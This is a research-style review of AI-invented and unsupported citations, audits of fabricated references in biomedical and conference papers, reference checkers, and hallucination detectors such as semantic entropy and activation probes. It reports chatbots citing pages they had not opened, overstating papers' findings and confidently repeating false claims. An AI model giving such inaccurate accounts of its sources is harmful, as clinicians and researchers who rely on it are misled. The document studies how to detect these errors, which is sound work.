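The agents often cited pages they had not opened. On one set of questions, GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna worked mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, which is too short to include many of a paper's limitations. To test whether this caused the overstatement, Singha Roy and colleagues gave both models the full text of the cited documents. Material overstatement fell only from 29% to 23% of conclusions for Luna and from 61% to 51% for Sonnet. When the prompt also told the models to match their claims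 to the evidence, the rates fell to 12% for Luna and 25% for Sonnet. Not reading the sources is therefore part of the cause, but models can still overstate a paper's findings when they have its full text.

It is less clear that search creates these errors. Kutluay and Kondil describe a radiology study of an early version of ChatGPT in which researchers could find only 124 of 343 references, and only 47 of those 124 gave adequate support. Citing real papers that didn't support the answer was therefore already common before search became standard. Search probably removes many invented papers but leaves this older problem in place, and more searching may add to it, as in the test by Onweller's team.

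### When nobody recorded whether the chatbot searched

ChatGPT decides whether to search, even when the function is available. Bernstein and colleagues left this choice to the chatbot and did not record what it did, so the 7% of references they found to be invented has more than one possible explanation. If ChatGPT-5 invents 20% of references when it writes from memory and none when it searches, searching for about 64% of them would produce that rate. But it could also have searched every time and still invented 7%, which would mean that search leaves a substantial problem.

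The same gap weakens the cardiology study. Search was available throughout, but the study did not report whether ChatGPT-5 used it for each request, and it did not include a condition with search switched off. The short lists might have been free of invented papers because ChatGPT-5 found real ones online, or because it had already learned ten well-known papers on each topic. Comparing the study with the open-fracture study does not help distinguish these explanations, since the two differ in subject, model version, quota and definition of fabrication.

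ChatGPT-5 probably wrote many of its references from memory rather than copying them from PubMed pages, because more than a third of the PMIDs were wrong. Rao and colleagues classed four older OpenAI models as search systems, but found that none of the models' dead links had ever been archived, which suggests that the addresses did not come from search results.

Clinicians can still get a rough idea from these studies of what to expect from the default product. But the studies can't show how much search helps, or whether a newer model invents fewer references than an older one. That would require asking one model the same questions with search forced on and then switched off, and checking whether each reference exists and supports the claim it's cited for.

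## How many invented references reach published papers

Two audits from May 2026 estimated how many invented references get past authors, reviewers and editors. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), a letter to *The Lancet*, counted 4,046 in biomedical papers from just over three years. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated 146,932 for 2025 alone. Each audit examined about 2.5 million papers, so sample size doesn't explain why the second total is 36 times the first.

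### Checking references one at a time

Topaz and colleagues scanned papers from January 2023 to mid-February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. These papers contain 125.6 million references, and the team checked the 97.1 million that had a PubMed ID (PMID). Its software compared the details of each reference in the citing paper with the official record for its PMID. When the two didn't match, an automatic filter removed garbled text, and a language model (Claude 3.5 Haiku) removed references that only shortened or reworded a real title. The software then searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Google Scholar and two large catalogues of scholarly work, Crossref and OpenAlex. The team counted a reference as fabricated if it appeared in none of the four.

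By this measure, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 between January and mid-February 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references. In the worst example it describes, a 2025 paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated. All 18 fitted the paper's narrow subject and named real urologists. Review articles were affected 57% more often than other papers. This is a particular concern in medicine because guidelines often rely on reviews.

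Fabricated references are so rare that even a very accurate checker can produce mostly false alarms. If a checker wrongly flagged 0.1% of real references, it would produce 97,000 false flags among 97 million references. If it also correctly flagged 4,046 fabricated references, about 96% of its flags would be wrong.

Topaz and colleagues did far better than this. Three reviewers checked 500 entries without seeing how the software had classified them. From their results, the software's estimated precision, the share of flagged references that are fabricated, was 91%. That implies roughly 360 of the 4,046 flagged references were flagged wrongly, or about four for every million references checked.

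Filters this strict probably discard some fabricated references too. The validation did not measure recall, the share of all fabricated references that the software finds, so it gives no estimate of how many.

The audit checked only references with a PMID, so it probably missed many more fabricated ones. A paper that doesn't exist has no PMID, so the audit could find a fabricated reference only if it carried another paper's PMID. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) suggested that publishers' software, or PubMed Central's own, adds most of these wrong numbers when it matches a reference to the wrong paper. If so, the audit found mainly the fabricated references that this software had mismatched. The rest would be among the 28.5 million references that the team left out.

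### Estimating the total from a rise in unmatched references

Zhao and colleagues searched for reference titles in a database built from OpenAlex and a similar catalogue, Semantic Scholar. They then used a language model to set aside news articles and other non-academic sources and to correct badly extracted titles, and searched Google Scholar for the rest. They did not try to decide which individual references were invented.

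Some references had no match even before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, because the catalogues omit some real works and software sometimes misreads a title. The share of unmatched references had been fairly stable, so Zhao and colleagues treated it as their method's normal error rate and counted only the increase since then as invented references. If 0.3% of references had no match before ChatGPT and 0.7% had none later, they would estimate that 0.4% were invented, or 4,000 in a month with a million references. About 57% of the unmatched references (0.4 ÷ 0.7) would then be invented, although the method doesn't show which ones.

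The team applied this to PubMed Central and to three collections of preprints, which are papers that authors post without waiting for peer review. In August 2025 the estimated share of invented references was 0.21% on bioRxiv (biology), 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing) and 1.91% on SSRN (mainly social science and law).

The annual total of 146,932 is partly a forecast. The data ended in August, so Zhao and colleagues fitted an exponential growth curve to project the remaining months. Nearly two thirds of the August total came from PubMed Central, where they examined a random 10% of papers and evidently scaled up the result.

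Both audits covered PubMed Central. In late 2025, Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers there, or about 0.013% of the references they checked. Zhao's estimate for the same collection is 0.27%, about 20 times as high. The other three collections therefore explain little of the disagreement, most of which must come from the methods.

The PMID restriction is probably the main reason, and the handling of Google Scholar entries may be another. Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them, so an invented paper can appear there after just one paper cites it. Zhao and colleagues accepted such an entry as real only if at least three papers had cited or mentioned the work. Without a rule like this, a search would count some invented references as real.

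Zhao's method can also overestimate invention, because anything else that made references harder to match after 2022, such as delays in cataloguing the newest papers, would look like a rise in invented references. To test for this, students searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each collection, and the shares they found to be invented were broadly in line with the estimates. The samples are too small to confirm the exact rates, but the results make it unlikely that other causes explain most of the rise. The *Lancet* count is therefore best treated as a minimum, and Zhao's total as a rough guide to the true scale.

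### Who or what invents them

Neither audit can establish how a particular reference was invented. According to Practical Neurology, Topaz and colleagues considered three possible causes: careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct, and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts. In one surgical journal, the same two authors appeared on 11 papers that together contained 15 fabricated references and covered subjects as varied as gene editing and gut bacteria.

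AI is still the most likely cause of most of the increase. On arXiv, Zhao and colleagues found more invented references in papers whose abstracts showed signs of AI writing, and in subfields where such signs were common. The increase came mainly from papers with a small share of invented references, as we would expect if authors copied a chatbot's suggestions without checking each one. Authors who cited invented references also tended to be less experienced. Their papers' last authors had published 27% to 73% less before 2023 than those on comparable papers, depending on the collection.

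Both audits found that the steepest rise in invented references began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Publication time can't fully explain this delay. Topaz and colleagues point out that journals take 100 to 200 days to publish a submission, but the preprint collections showed the same delay, and authors can post a preprint within days. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rise reflects newer assistants that search the web and compile citations automatically. Their explanation is compatible with evidence that search makes each reference more reliable, because total errors can still grow if people ask for many more references.

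*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026), a study of conferences on language technology, notes that authors can copy invented references from faulty secondary sources, so some may not come directly from a chatbot.

### From 17% to 0.14%

Audit software can create the errors it is meant to detect. In January 2026 H. Kemal İlter of Bakırçay University in Turkey reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced to any work. A reader's question about how this figure fitted with the paper's breakdown of errors led İlter to repeat the audit. The corrected version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors* (İlter, 2026), appeared in November and puts the share of fabricated references at 0.14%.

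The original software extracted the references from PDF files, a process that often loses the spaces between words, so a DOI could run into the text after it. The software then looked up the whole string, found nothing and recorded the identifier as invented. It also mistook pieces of tables and captions for references. None of the 939 citations it had labelled as phantoms was fabricated. The new audit automatically confirmed that 652 were real works, and another 208 matched no reference in the papers.

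The software had also failed to extract any citations from 16 of the 50 papers. Three of those 16 contained nine of the 13 fabricated references that İlter eventually found.

For the new audit, İlter read the reference lists from the source files authors uploaded to arXiv. Automated searches confirmed 8,645 of the 9,012 references that could be checked, and İlter reviewed the doubtful ones individually, with help from Claude. Eleven of the 13 fabricated references were in two papers. The published 95% confidence interval, 0.08% to 0.25%, is probably too narrow because it assumes that each reference is independent. Another 50 papers might easily have included no badly affected paper or several. The result does not contradict Zhao's higher estimate for arXiv.

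Nine of the 13 fabricated references mixed details of real publications with false details. One cited a real 2023 paper, Self-Refine, with the correct arXiv number but with invented authors and the words "with GPT-4" added to the title. A reader who followed the number would find a real paper on the right subject and might not check the other details. The automated search had flagged only five of the 13 as suspected fabrications and had classed the other eight as partial matches to real titles.

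Nature (2026) describes a similar case involving the researcher Guillaume Cabanac. A citation had a title resembling that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 and never formally published, but the citation listed *Nature* as the journal and gave a DOI that did not lead to the preprint.

### Invented references at conferences

Peer reviewers do not reliably catch invented references, even when they specialize in AI. Three to five reviewers read each paper accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, later scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers. It found 100 invented references in 53 papers, about 1% of those scanned, and its staff checked each reference.

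In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) classified 66 of the 100 references as complete inventions, including an article by "John Smith and Jane Doe". Another 27 combined real and false details, and four gave a working identifier for a different paper. One of the invented references had already appeared in an early version of another group's preprint, so a model may have learned it there.

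In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) examined research on computing education published since 2021. They used software and some manual checking to pick out 464 suspicious references, then searched for each one. Thirty were fabricated, and these appeared in 14 papers, all from 2025 or 2026. At one annual conference, the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the number of fabricated references rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of papers had at least one.

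In 17 of the 30, the title was real but some or all of the author names were false. Zhao's method would have accepted all 17, because it checks only whether the title exists. Denny and colleagues' total is also a minimum, because their software could not match nearly 74,000 references to the publisher's records, and they considered only the 904 of these that seemed to cite other work on computing education.

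These conferences had a higher share of affected papers than the one in 277 that Topaz and colleagues found in biomedicine, but the methods differ too much for a direct comparison. Zhao and colleagues, who used broadly the same method for every field, also found markedly higher rates in computer science and social science.

### How reference checkers work

Suppose a chatbot invents a trial of drug B and the clinician cites it in a paper. A reference checker first finds the reference and splits it into title, authors, journal, year and DOI, a step called parsing. It then searches scholarly databases for these details, compares the closest records with the reference, and gives each match a score or a label, such as "verified", "mismatch" or "not found". A person should examine the doubtful cases, since "not found" can mean that the work is invented, that the databases don't include it, or that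 the checker parsed the title incorrectly.

*Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) presents CiteTracer, which uses language models to help with several of these steps. One model rereads an image of each reference to correct parsing errors. The system then searches references it has already verified, any link in the reference, several scholarly databases and finally the open web, stopping as soon as it confirms that the reference is real. Simple rules compare the details, and language models judge cases that the rules can't settle. CiteTracer can also label a reference as uncertain, which many checkers can't do.

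In their July 2026 review, *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr tested five other checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had already verified by hand that 71 were sound and 33 had problems, ranging from wrong authors or DOIs to works that nobody could find.

| Checker | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
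| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one problem but flagged half of the sound references. If a journal received 1,000 submissions with 50 references each, and 0.27% of those references, or 135, were invented, RefChecker would catch about 131 of them at the rates in the table. It would also wrongly flag some 25,000 real references, or about 190 for each invented one it caught. Three documents are too few to give reliable rates, and a larger test might well find fewer false alarms. But the false-alarm rate would have to be far lower before a journal could act on a flag without checking it.

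CiteTracer did much better in its developers' tests, correctly classifying 97.1% of 2,450 references, most of which the team had deliberately altered, and 97.5% of 1,000 biomedical references. In the example above, a 3% error rate on real references would still leave the journal with about 1,500 false alarms to check.

The true rate could also be higher, because Li and colleagues took the original references from public databases and preferred those with the most complete details. Papers also cite theses, reports and other works that databases often omit. In a third test, CiteTracer caught 97.1% of 957 fabricated references from papers that two conferences had rejected. That test included no sound references, so it could not measure the false-alarm rate. It also covered only fabrications that the conferences had already caught.

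Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) assembled 6,475 real references and 2,967 false ones for *CiteAudit*. They made most of the false ones by changing details of real references and took the other 467 from real documents. GPTZero's checker caught 72% of each kind of false reference. If it missed a similar share at NeurIPS, the accepted papers contained nearly 140 invented references, not just the 100 it found. Shi and colleagues report that their own checker performed better overall than the commercial and open-source ones they tested.

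Errors in the databases can mislead any checker. When Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors didn't seem to match the publisher's records, the most common reason was an error in the publisher's data. In one case, the surname "Chesñevar" had become "Ches nevar".

Zhao and colleagues also found that Google Scholar lists a growing number of works that don't match any real publication and appear there only because other papers cite them. A checker that accepts such an entry as proof that the work exists will approve the next paper that cites it. These checkers don't catch real papers that are misused, either. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate or biased AI-generated citations are the bigger problem.

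### What journals, conferences and archives have done

Most invented references got through the checks in place by 2025. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who do not systematically examine reference lists. The team also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints containing unmatched references with their published journal versions, and estimated that 85.3% of the invented references remained. The rate was lowest in the most cited tenth of journals and highest in the least cited tenth, with no clear pattern in between.

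ICLR 2026, another leading AI conference, rejected 647 submissions for invented references without sending them through full review. Badalova and Mayr report that final checks at ACL 2026, the main conference on language technology, found citations to nonexistent work in more than 100 papers that reviewers had already accepted. According to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*, arXiv has threatened authors who submit unchecked AI output, including invented references, with a one-year ban. Such penalties could seriously harm an honest author if the software raises a false alarm, so people need to confirm what it finds.

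Journals have mostly been more cautious. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it returns papers with doubtful references to their authors and usually rejects those in which more than a small proportion are doubtful. PLOS was still exploring ways to screen references across its journals. Renee Hoch, its head of publication ethics, said PLOS does not automatically treat fabricated references as misconduct, because misconduct involves intent.

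Few of the published papers with invented references have been corrected. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, all but about 45, when Topaz and colleagues did their audit in February 2026, three months before the results appeared. Many of the papers were only a few months old, and some publishers may not have known about the problem. The figure shows that journals were not finding these references themselves, but it doesn't cover how they responded once the audit was public.

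Editors and researchers disagree about how journals should respond. In a commentary on the audit, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of major medical journals, argue that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference, because its authors are responsible for everything in it. They think retractions would also make other authors check their references more carefully. David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, thinks the decision to retract should depend on how much the paper's results rely on the reference.

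Topaz similarly considers a correction more proportionate when one or two invented references are incidental to the findings, and would reserve retraction for papers whose conclusions depend on them. Most of the affected papers have only one or two fabricated references, so they would avoid retraction under this rule if those references are incidental. The audit did not record how important each reference was to the paper's argument, so somebody would have to read the papers to find out.

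## Whether detectors can catch an error the model repeats with confidence

An editor can look up whether a paper exists, but no catalogue lists the right answer to every question a clinician might ask. Researchers have therefore built detectors that estimate how likely an answer is to be false. Some compare a model's repeated answers to the same question, some analyze its internal activations, and others check the answer against a source.

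Asking a model the same question several times exposes errors that change between answers, but an error it repeats every time can't be told apart from a correct answer by the answers alone. Researchers disagree about whether the model's activations still distinguish the two, or whether only an outside source can.

### Asking the same question ten times

The simplest detectors, called self-consistency checks, repeat a question and treat disagreement among the answers as a warning. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) compares the answers' meanings instead of their words, because answers worded differently, such as "halve the dose" and "give 50% of the usual amount", can mean the same thing.

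Their method has a model answer the question ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ. A second language model then sorts the answers into groups, putting two answers together if each implies the other in the context of the question. The last step is to calculate the semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread across the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

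Here p is a group's share of the answers, and Σ means adding up p ln p over all the groups. A fuller version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, but simple counting works about as well and needs only the text of the answers.

Suppose the clinician asks ten times for the dose of drug B for a patient whose kidneys are failing. Five answers give half the usual dose, three give the full dose and two give a quarter. The semantic entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.03 nats, the unit for entropy with natural logarithms. If all ten answers gave different doses, the entropy would reach its maximum for ten answers, about 2.30 nats.

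If all ten answers give the full dose, which is wrong for this patient, there is one group with p = 1, and the entropy is 0 because ln 1 = 0. Ten correct answers would also have an entropy of 0, so entropy doesn't distinguish a stable error from a correct answer. The method can also miss an error that the model doesn't always repeat. If the model gives the wrong dose 95% of the time, there is about a 60% chance that all ten answers will give it (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60).

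Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six models from 2023, with questions on trivia, general knowledge, life sciences and arithmetic. They used the same ranking score as Naboulsi did for the citation probe (AUROC), where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on wording and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true.

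The method can group answers incorrectly. In one test, it put "1 October 1998" and "1998" in different groups, so it flagged a correct answer. Doses could cause the same problem, since "500 mg a day" and "250 mg twice a day" may or may not count as the same advice.

For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and put those questions to GPT-4 again. This lets a detector flag a particular sentence, but it would not have helped with stable errors. They designed the method for arbitrary errors and explicitly exclude those that a model has learned from false training text.

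### Two meanings of "confabulation"

In their 2024 paper, Farquhar and colleagues look for errors they call confabulations, meaning answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. Their example is a model that names the target of the cancer drug sotorasib correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. In October 2026 Kim and colleagues used the word in nearly the opposite sense, for an error that remains however the question is worded. They call an error a semantic illusion if some rewording or repeat attempt produces the right answer, as it does in the sotorasib example.

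The two senses can overlap. The chatbot that gave three different wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai was confabulating in the 2024 sense. If no rewording of the question would have produced the right date, it was also confabulating in the 2026 sense. Semantic entropy can therefore catch some errors that persist under rewording, because the model may give a different wrong answer each time. "Persistent" and "recoverable" are clearer names for the 2026 categories.

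### Training a probe on activations

The most common kind of probe is linear. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability:

P(false) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z)

In this formula, h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. For example, with activations of 2 and −1, weights of 1.5 and 0.5, and b = −1, the total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.82. Real probes usually use several thousand activations.

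Researchers find the probe's weights by running the model on questions with known answers, labeling each answer right or wrong, and fitting the formula to the labels. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) did this in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* with three sizes of Qwen3 and 8,000 questions from MedQA, the medical licensing test. On other MedQA questions, the probe's ranking score was 0.51 for the smallest model, 0.70 for the middle one and 0.74 for the largest.

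A few trained vectors can be added to the model's input, where they act like extra words chosen to bring out the signal. Adding them raised the probe's score for the largest model to 0.84 but made almost no difference for the smallest. In eight of nine tests across medicine, trivia and mathematics, the probe with these vectors did better before the model had written its answer than the probe without them did afterwards. The signal must therefore come partly from the question. A probe may be detecting that a question is hard for the model, which is useful but doesn't show that a particular answer is false.

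Probes need little computation to run, because the model has already computed the activations while writing its answer. Fitting a plain linear probe is also quick, though the improved version took about 85 minutes of processor time in one case and 27 hours in another. The main practical obstacle is access to the activations, which a hospital using a commercial chatbot doesn't have.

Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, avoid this by applying a probe to the internal activations of a second model. This observer model is given the source text, the question and the finished answer, and generates no text. The probe averages the observer's middle-layer activations over the answer and estimates the probability that the source fails to support some part of the answer. The team trained the probe on 15,090 answers in which people had marked unsupported passages.

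With four observers, the ranking score was between 0.879 and 0.894, and checking an answer took 60 to 198 milliseconds. One probe worked for answers from six models. When the team asked the same observers directly whether the source supported the answer, the score was 0.42 to 0.73, so their activations contained information missing from their replies.

This probe checks whether an answer agrees with a text, so it will mark "drug A" as supported if the text is the old guideline. It also cuts off input after 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words, and many guidelines are much longer.

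### Checking each claim against a source

External detectors compare the answer with documents. SourceCheckup, an early medical example, splits a chatbot's answer into separate statements and has a language model, GPT-4, judge whether the cited sources support each one. According to Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*, GPT-4 agreed with the consensus of doctors more often than the doctors agreed with each other.

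*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used SourceCheckup to test seven models on 800 medical questions. Depending on the model, the cited sources did not fully support between 50% and 90% of answers. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers were not fully supported. If unsupported statements occurred at random, an answer with five statements would have at least one about 83% of the time. They evidently cluster in some answers, so identifying those answers is more useful than warning readers about all of them.

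A claim may be unsafe to act on even if the cited page supports it. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions: whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the person and the decision. The last depends on how recent the source is and which patients it covers. SourceCheckup checks whether the source supports the claim, so an answer that cites the old guideline for drug A would pass.

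*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that uses a fixed collection of guidelines in place of the chatbot's own citations. GPT-4o writes an answer from retrieved guideline passages, then splits it into claims, usually about seven. For each claim, the system retrieves the seven most relevant passages, and GPT-4o marks the claim true or false. The system rewrites false claims and checks them again, up to three times, before it revises the whole answer. It also treats the clinician's question as a source, so it doesn't reject a detail about the patient just because the guidelines don't mention it.

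Medically trained reviewers checked its verdicts on four sets of questions.

| Questions | False claims caught | True claims passed | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer (50), used to choose the prompts | 78% | 96% | 66% |
| Prostate and breast cancer (60) | 47% | 100% | 100% |
| Real patients discussed by a tumour board (40) | 46% | 99% | 85% |
| Neurology (65) | 52% | 100% | 86% |

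The system rarely flagged a true claim, but it caught only about half of the false ones outside the set used to choose its prompts. The 80% detection rate given in the abstract matches only the results on that set. Even so, the checks improved half of the tumour-board answers and made 7.5% worse.

The missed claims show that a checker can have a reliable source and still not use it well. The search may return the wrong passage, or the passage may need interpretation. GPT-4o also judged its own answers here, and it may misread a passage the same way twice. Checking claims one by one also can't reveal what the answer leaves out.

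### Sixteen detectors on the same answers

Studies of detectors use different models, questions and definitions of error, so their scores are hard to compare. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on the same answers from four small open models, using 17 datasets. None of these detectors checked outside sources. The table gives average ranking scores on question answering for eight of them.

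| Detector and what it uses | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| SelfCheckGPT: contradictions among repeated answers | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Perplexity: token probabilities | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Self-evaluation: probability that the model calls its answer false | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
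| SAPLMA: probe trained on labelled answers | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| MIND: probe trained without labels | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| CCS: another unlabelled method using activations | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

The best detectors were probes, which read a model's activations. CCS also reads activations but was among the worst, so access to a model's internals does not guarantee a good detector. On Qwen3, asking the model to judge its own answer and reading the resulting probability worked almost as well as the best probes. Summarisation was hard for every detector, with none scoring above 0.70 on any of the four models.

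Semantic entropy scored much lower than its original average of 0.790. Li and colleagues sampled five answers instead of ten and included multiple-choice questions, which may explain part of the drop. The newer models may also make fewer unstable errors, but the benchmark has no separate counts of stable and unstable errors to check this against.

The comparison favours trained probes in one respect, because they were trained on 60% of each dataset and tested on questions from the same dataset, while semantic entropy needs no training. A good average score can also hide a complete failure on the errors that matter most. Cheang and colleagues found that about 16% of Llama 3 8B's errors came from familiar associations and looked like correct recall inside the model. If a probe scored 0.87 on all other errors and only 0.5 on these, its overall score would still be 0.81.

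*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports a much larger gap between probes and repeated answers, with ranking scores of 0.904 to 1.000 for linear probes and at most 0.541 for sampling methods. But the benchmarks, not the models, supplied the answers, one true and one false for each question, and the probes read the model's activations as it processed them. The sampling methods used only the question, so their scores could not depend on which answer was being judged. Aiersilan attributes their failure to this set-up. The result shows that a model's activations can be used to separate ready-made true and false statements, which is easier than finding the model's own errors.

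### Tests on errors that persist

Kim and colleagues tested more directly whether detectors can catch errors a model repeats with confidence. They put trivia and SimpleQA questions to two small models and labelled each wrong answer according to what happened when they reworded the question, changed the instructions or varied the randomness. About ten rewordings were enough for fairly consistent labels. They then ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting errors, giving each one only the original question.

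When no instruction mentioned uncertainty, 36% of the errors were persistent and 62% were recoverable. When the researchers added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know", 4% were persistent, and 32% counted as expressed uncertainty because the model had voiced doubt at least once. The model was therefore less certain of most of the persistent errors than it had seemed.

The remaining 4% were harder to detect. Seven detectors based on uncertainty missed an average of 34% of persistent errors under the original instructions and 50% of those left after the models could express doubt. They missed about 36% of recoverable errors in both cases. Miss rates varied widely between methods around the 50% average, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points.

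Of these detectors, those that read internal signals did best on persistent errors and caught them more often than recoverable ones. Those that relied on the answer's wording did worst, as expected when the wording shows no doubt. This is good evidence that activations contain useful information about at least some persistent errors. However, only methods that used outside knowledge could correct an appreciable share of the persistent errors they detected, and that share was only about 20%.

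*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed, 2026) proposes a different internal signal, sensitivity to small disturbances. The idea is that a model has learned a true fact from many contexts, so small disturbances should barely affect it, while a stable error may rest on a few memorised patterns and be more fragile, even if the model gives it the same high probability.

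To measure this, they find the key name in the model's answer and calculate a gradient, which describes how the weights in the last layer would have to change to make that name more probable. They then add random noise to the numerical form of the question and calculate the gradient again. The score is the size of the first gradient multiplied by how far the second one turns away from it:

score = |g₁| × (1 − cosine of the angle between g₁ and g₂)

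If the noise hardly changes the gradient's direction, the cosine is close to 1 and the score is close to 0. A large score suggests an error.

Liew and colleagues tested error detection on questions that Llama 2 7B (2023) and Llama 3 8B (2024) answered consistently in five attempts. Their method's ranking scores ranged from 0.70 to 0.78, compared with 0.58 to 0.71 for semantic entropy. The advantage was large on one of the three datasets but sometimes tiny on the other two, as when their method scored 0.766 and the simpler version of semantic entropy scored 0.761. Semantic entropy would have scored 0.5 if the answers had been perfectly consistent, so the test must have included some errors that varied a little.

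The method would be difficult to use in medicine. It needs access to the model's weights and works only when the answer contains a name, so it could not check an answer such as "half the usual dose". Liew and colleagues also expect it to flag some rare but true facts, because a model may have memorised these from only a few texts. They consider this acceptable caution, but it would produce many false alarms about rare diseases. By its own reasoning, the method should also miss outdated advice. Thousands of texts in many contexts recommended drug A, so that answer should be as firmly established in the model as a true fact.

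### False claims that follow from other false claims

In a long answer, a chatbot can also make confident errors that build on an earlier one. For example, it might invent a trial of drug B and then describe the trial's patients and results. The model may have been uncertain when it invented the trial, but once the trial is part of the text, it can generate the details with confidence because they fit what it has already written.

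*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, July 2026) examined this question in long answers by four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy, a measure of a model's uncertainty, was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run. These follow-on claims outnumbered first claims by nearly four to one across the four models, but by only about two to one in the largest. A detector that looks for uncertainty will therefore tend to give its weakest warnings on follow-on claims, which make up most of the false claims.

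Chakrabarti argues that no detector based only on a model's own probabilities can fully measure this risk. Chakrabarti compares the log probabilities that the model and a stronger one assign to each possible next token, and defines the risk as the variance of the difference between them. This variance depends on the stronger model's probabilities, which the weaker model does not have. In the experiments, the weaker model's uncertainty rose at the start of a false claim but halved within one token, while the variance took three to five tokens to halve.

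This is a strong objection to semantic entropy, but it does not rule out probes. A probe uses the model's activations, which contain more information than the output probabilities, and its training labels come from outside the model. The experiment compared false claims only with other false claims. Entropy that is 30% lower could still be higher than the entropy of true claims, so the result doesn't show how many follow-on claims a detector would miss.

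### New subjects, new languages and medicine

A detector for clinical use has to work on questions unlike those in its training data. Mrykhin and Malykh trained probes on two of their three datasets and tested them on the third, using Gemma 3 12B. After training on trivia and mathematics, the plain probe scored 0.51 on MedQA and the improved one 0.53, little better than guessing. A good score on trivia is therefore no evidence that a probe will work in a hospital. The datasets differ in format as well as subject, so a probe trained on other medical questions might transfer better.

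Farquhar and colleagues also found that a trained probe performed worse on datasets it hadn't seen. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no training data, but it still misses errors that the model repeats consistently.

Changing the language can cause a similar difficulty. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) tested detectors in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Detectors that read the model's activations did better than sampling methods. In languages with little training text, their performance usually fell much less than the accuracy of the models' answers. But a detector trained only on English worked poorly in the other languages. Adding labelled examples from each language to the training data largely solved the problem.

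Even when a detector transfers, the number of false alarms depends on how common errors are. Rathmayr and colleagues trained their probe on a mixture of models, and about 35% of the test answers contained unsupported content. For two models with unsupported content in near 10% of answers, the probe's F1 at the standard threshold fell to about 0.40. If it caught 80% of the bad answers, that F1 would mean only about 27% of its flags were right. Clinicians who saw nearly three false alarms for every real error would probably begin to ignore the flags.

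The length of a model's output may be a warning sign that takes less computation to check. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) found that models tend to write more on medical questions they get wrong. The paper did not test length as a detector, and length would probably do little to reveal an error that the model states with confidence.

### Can internal signals be enough?

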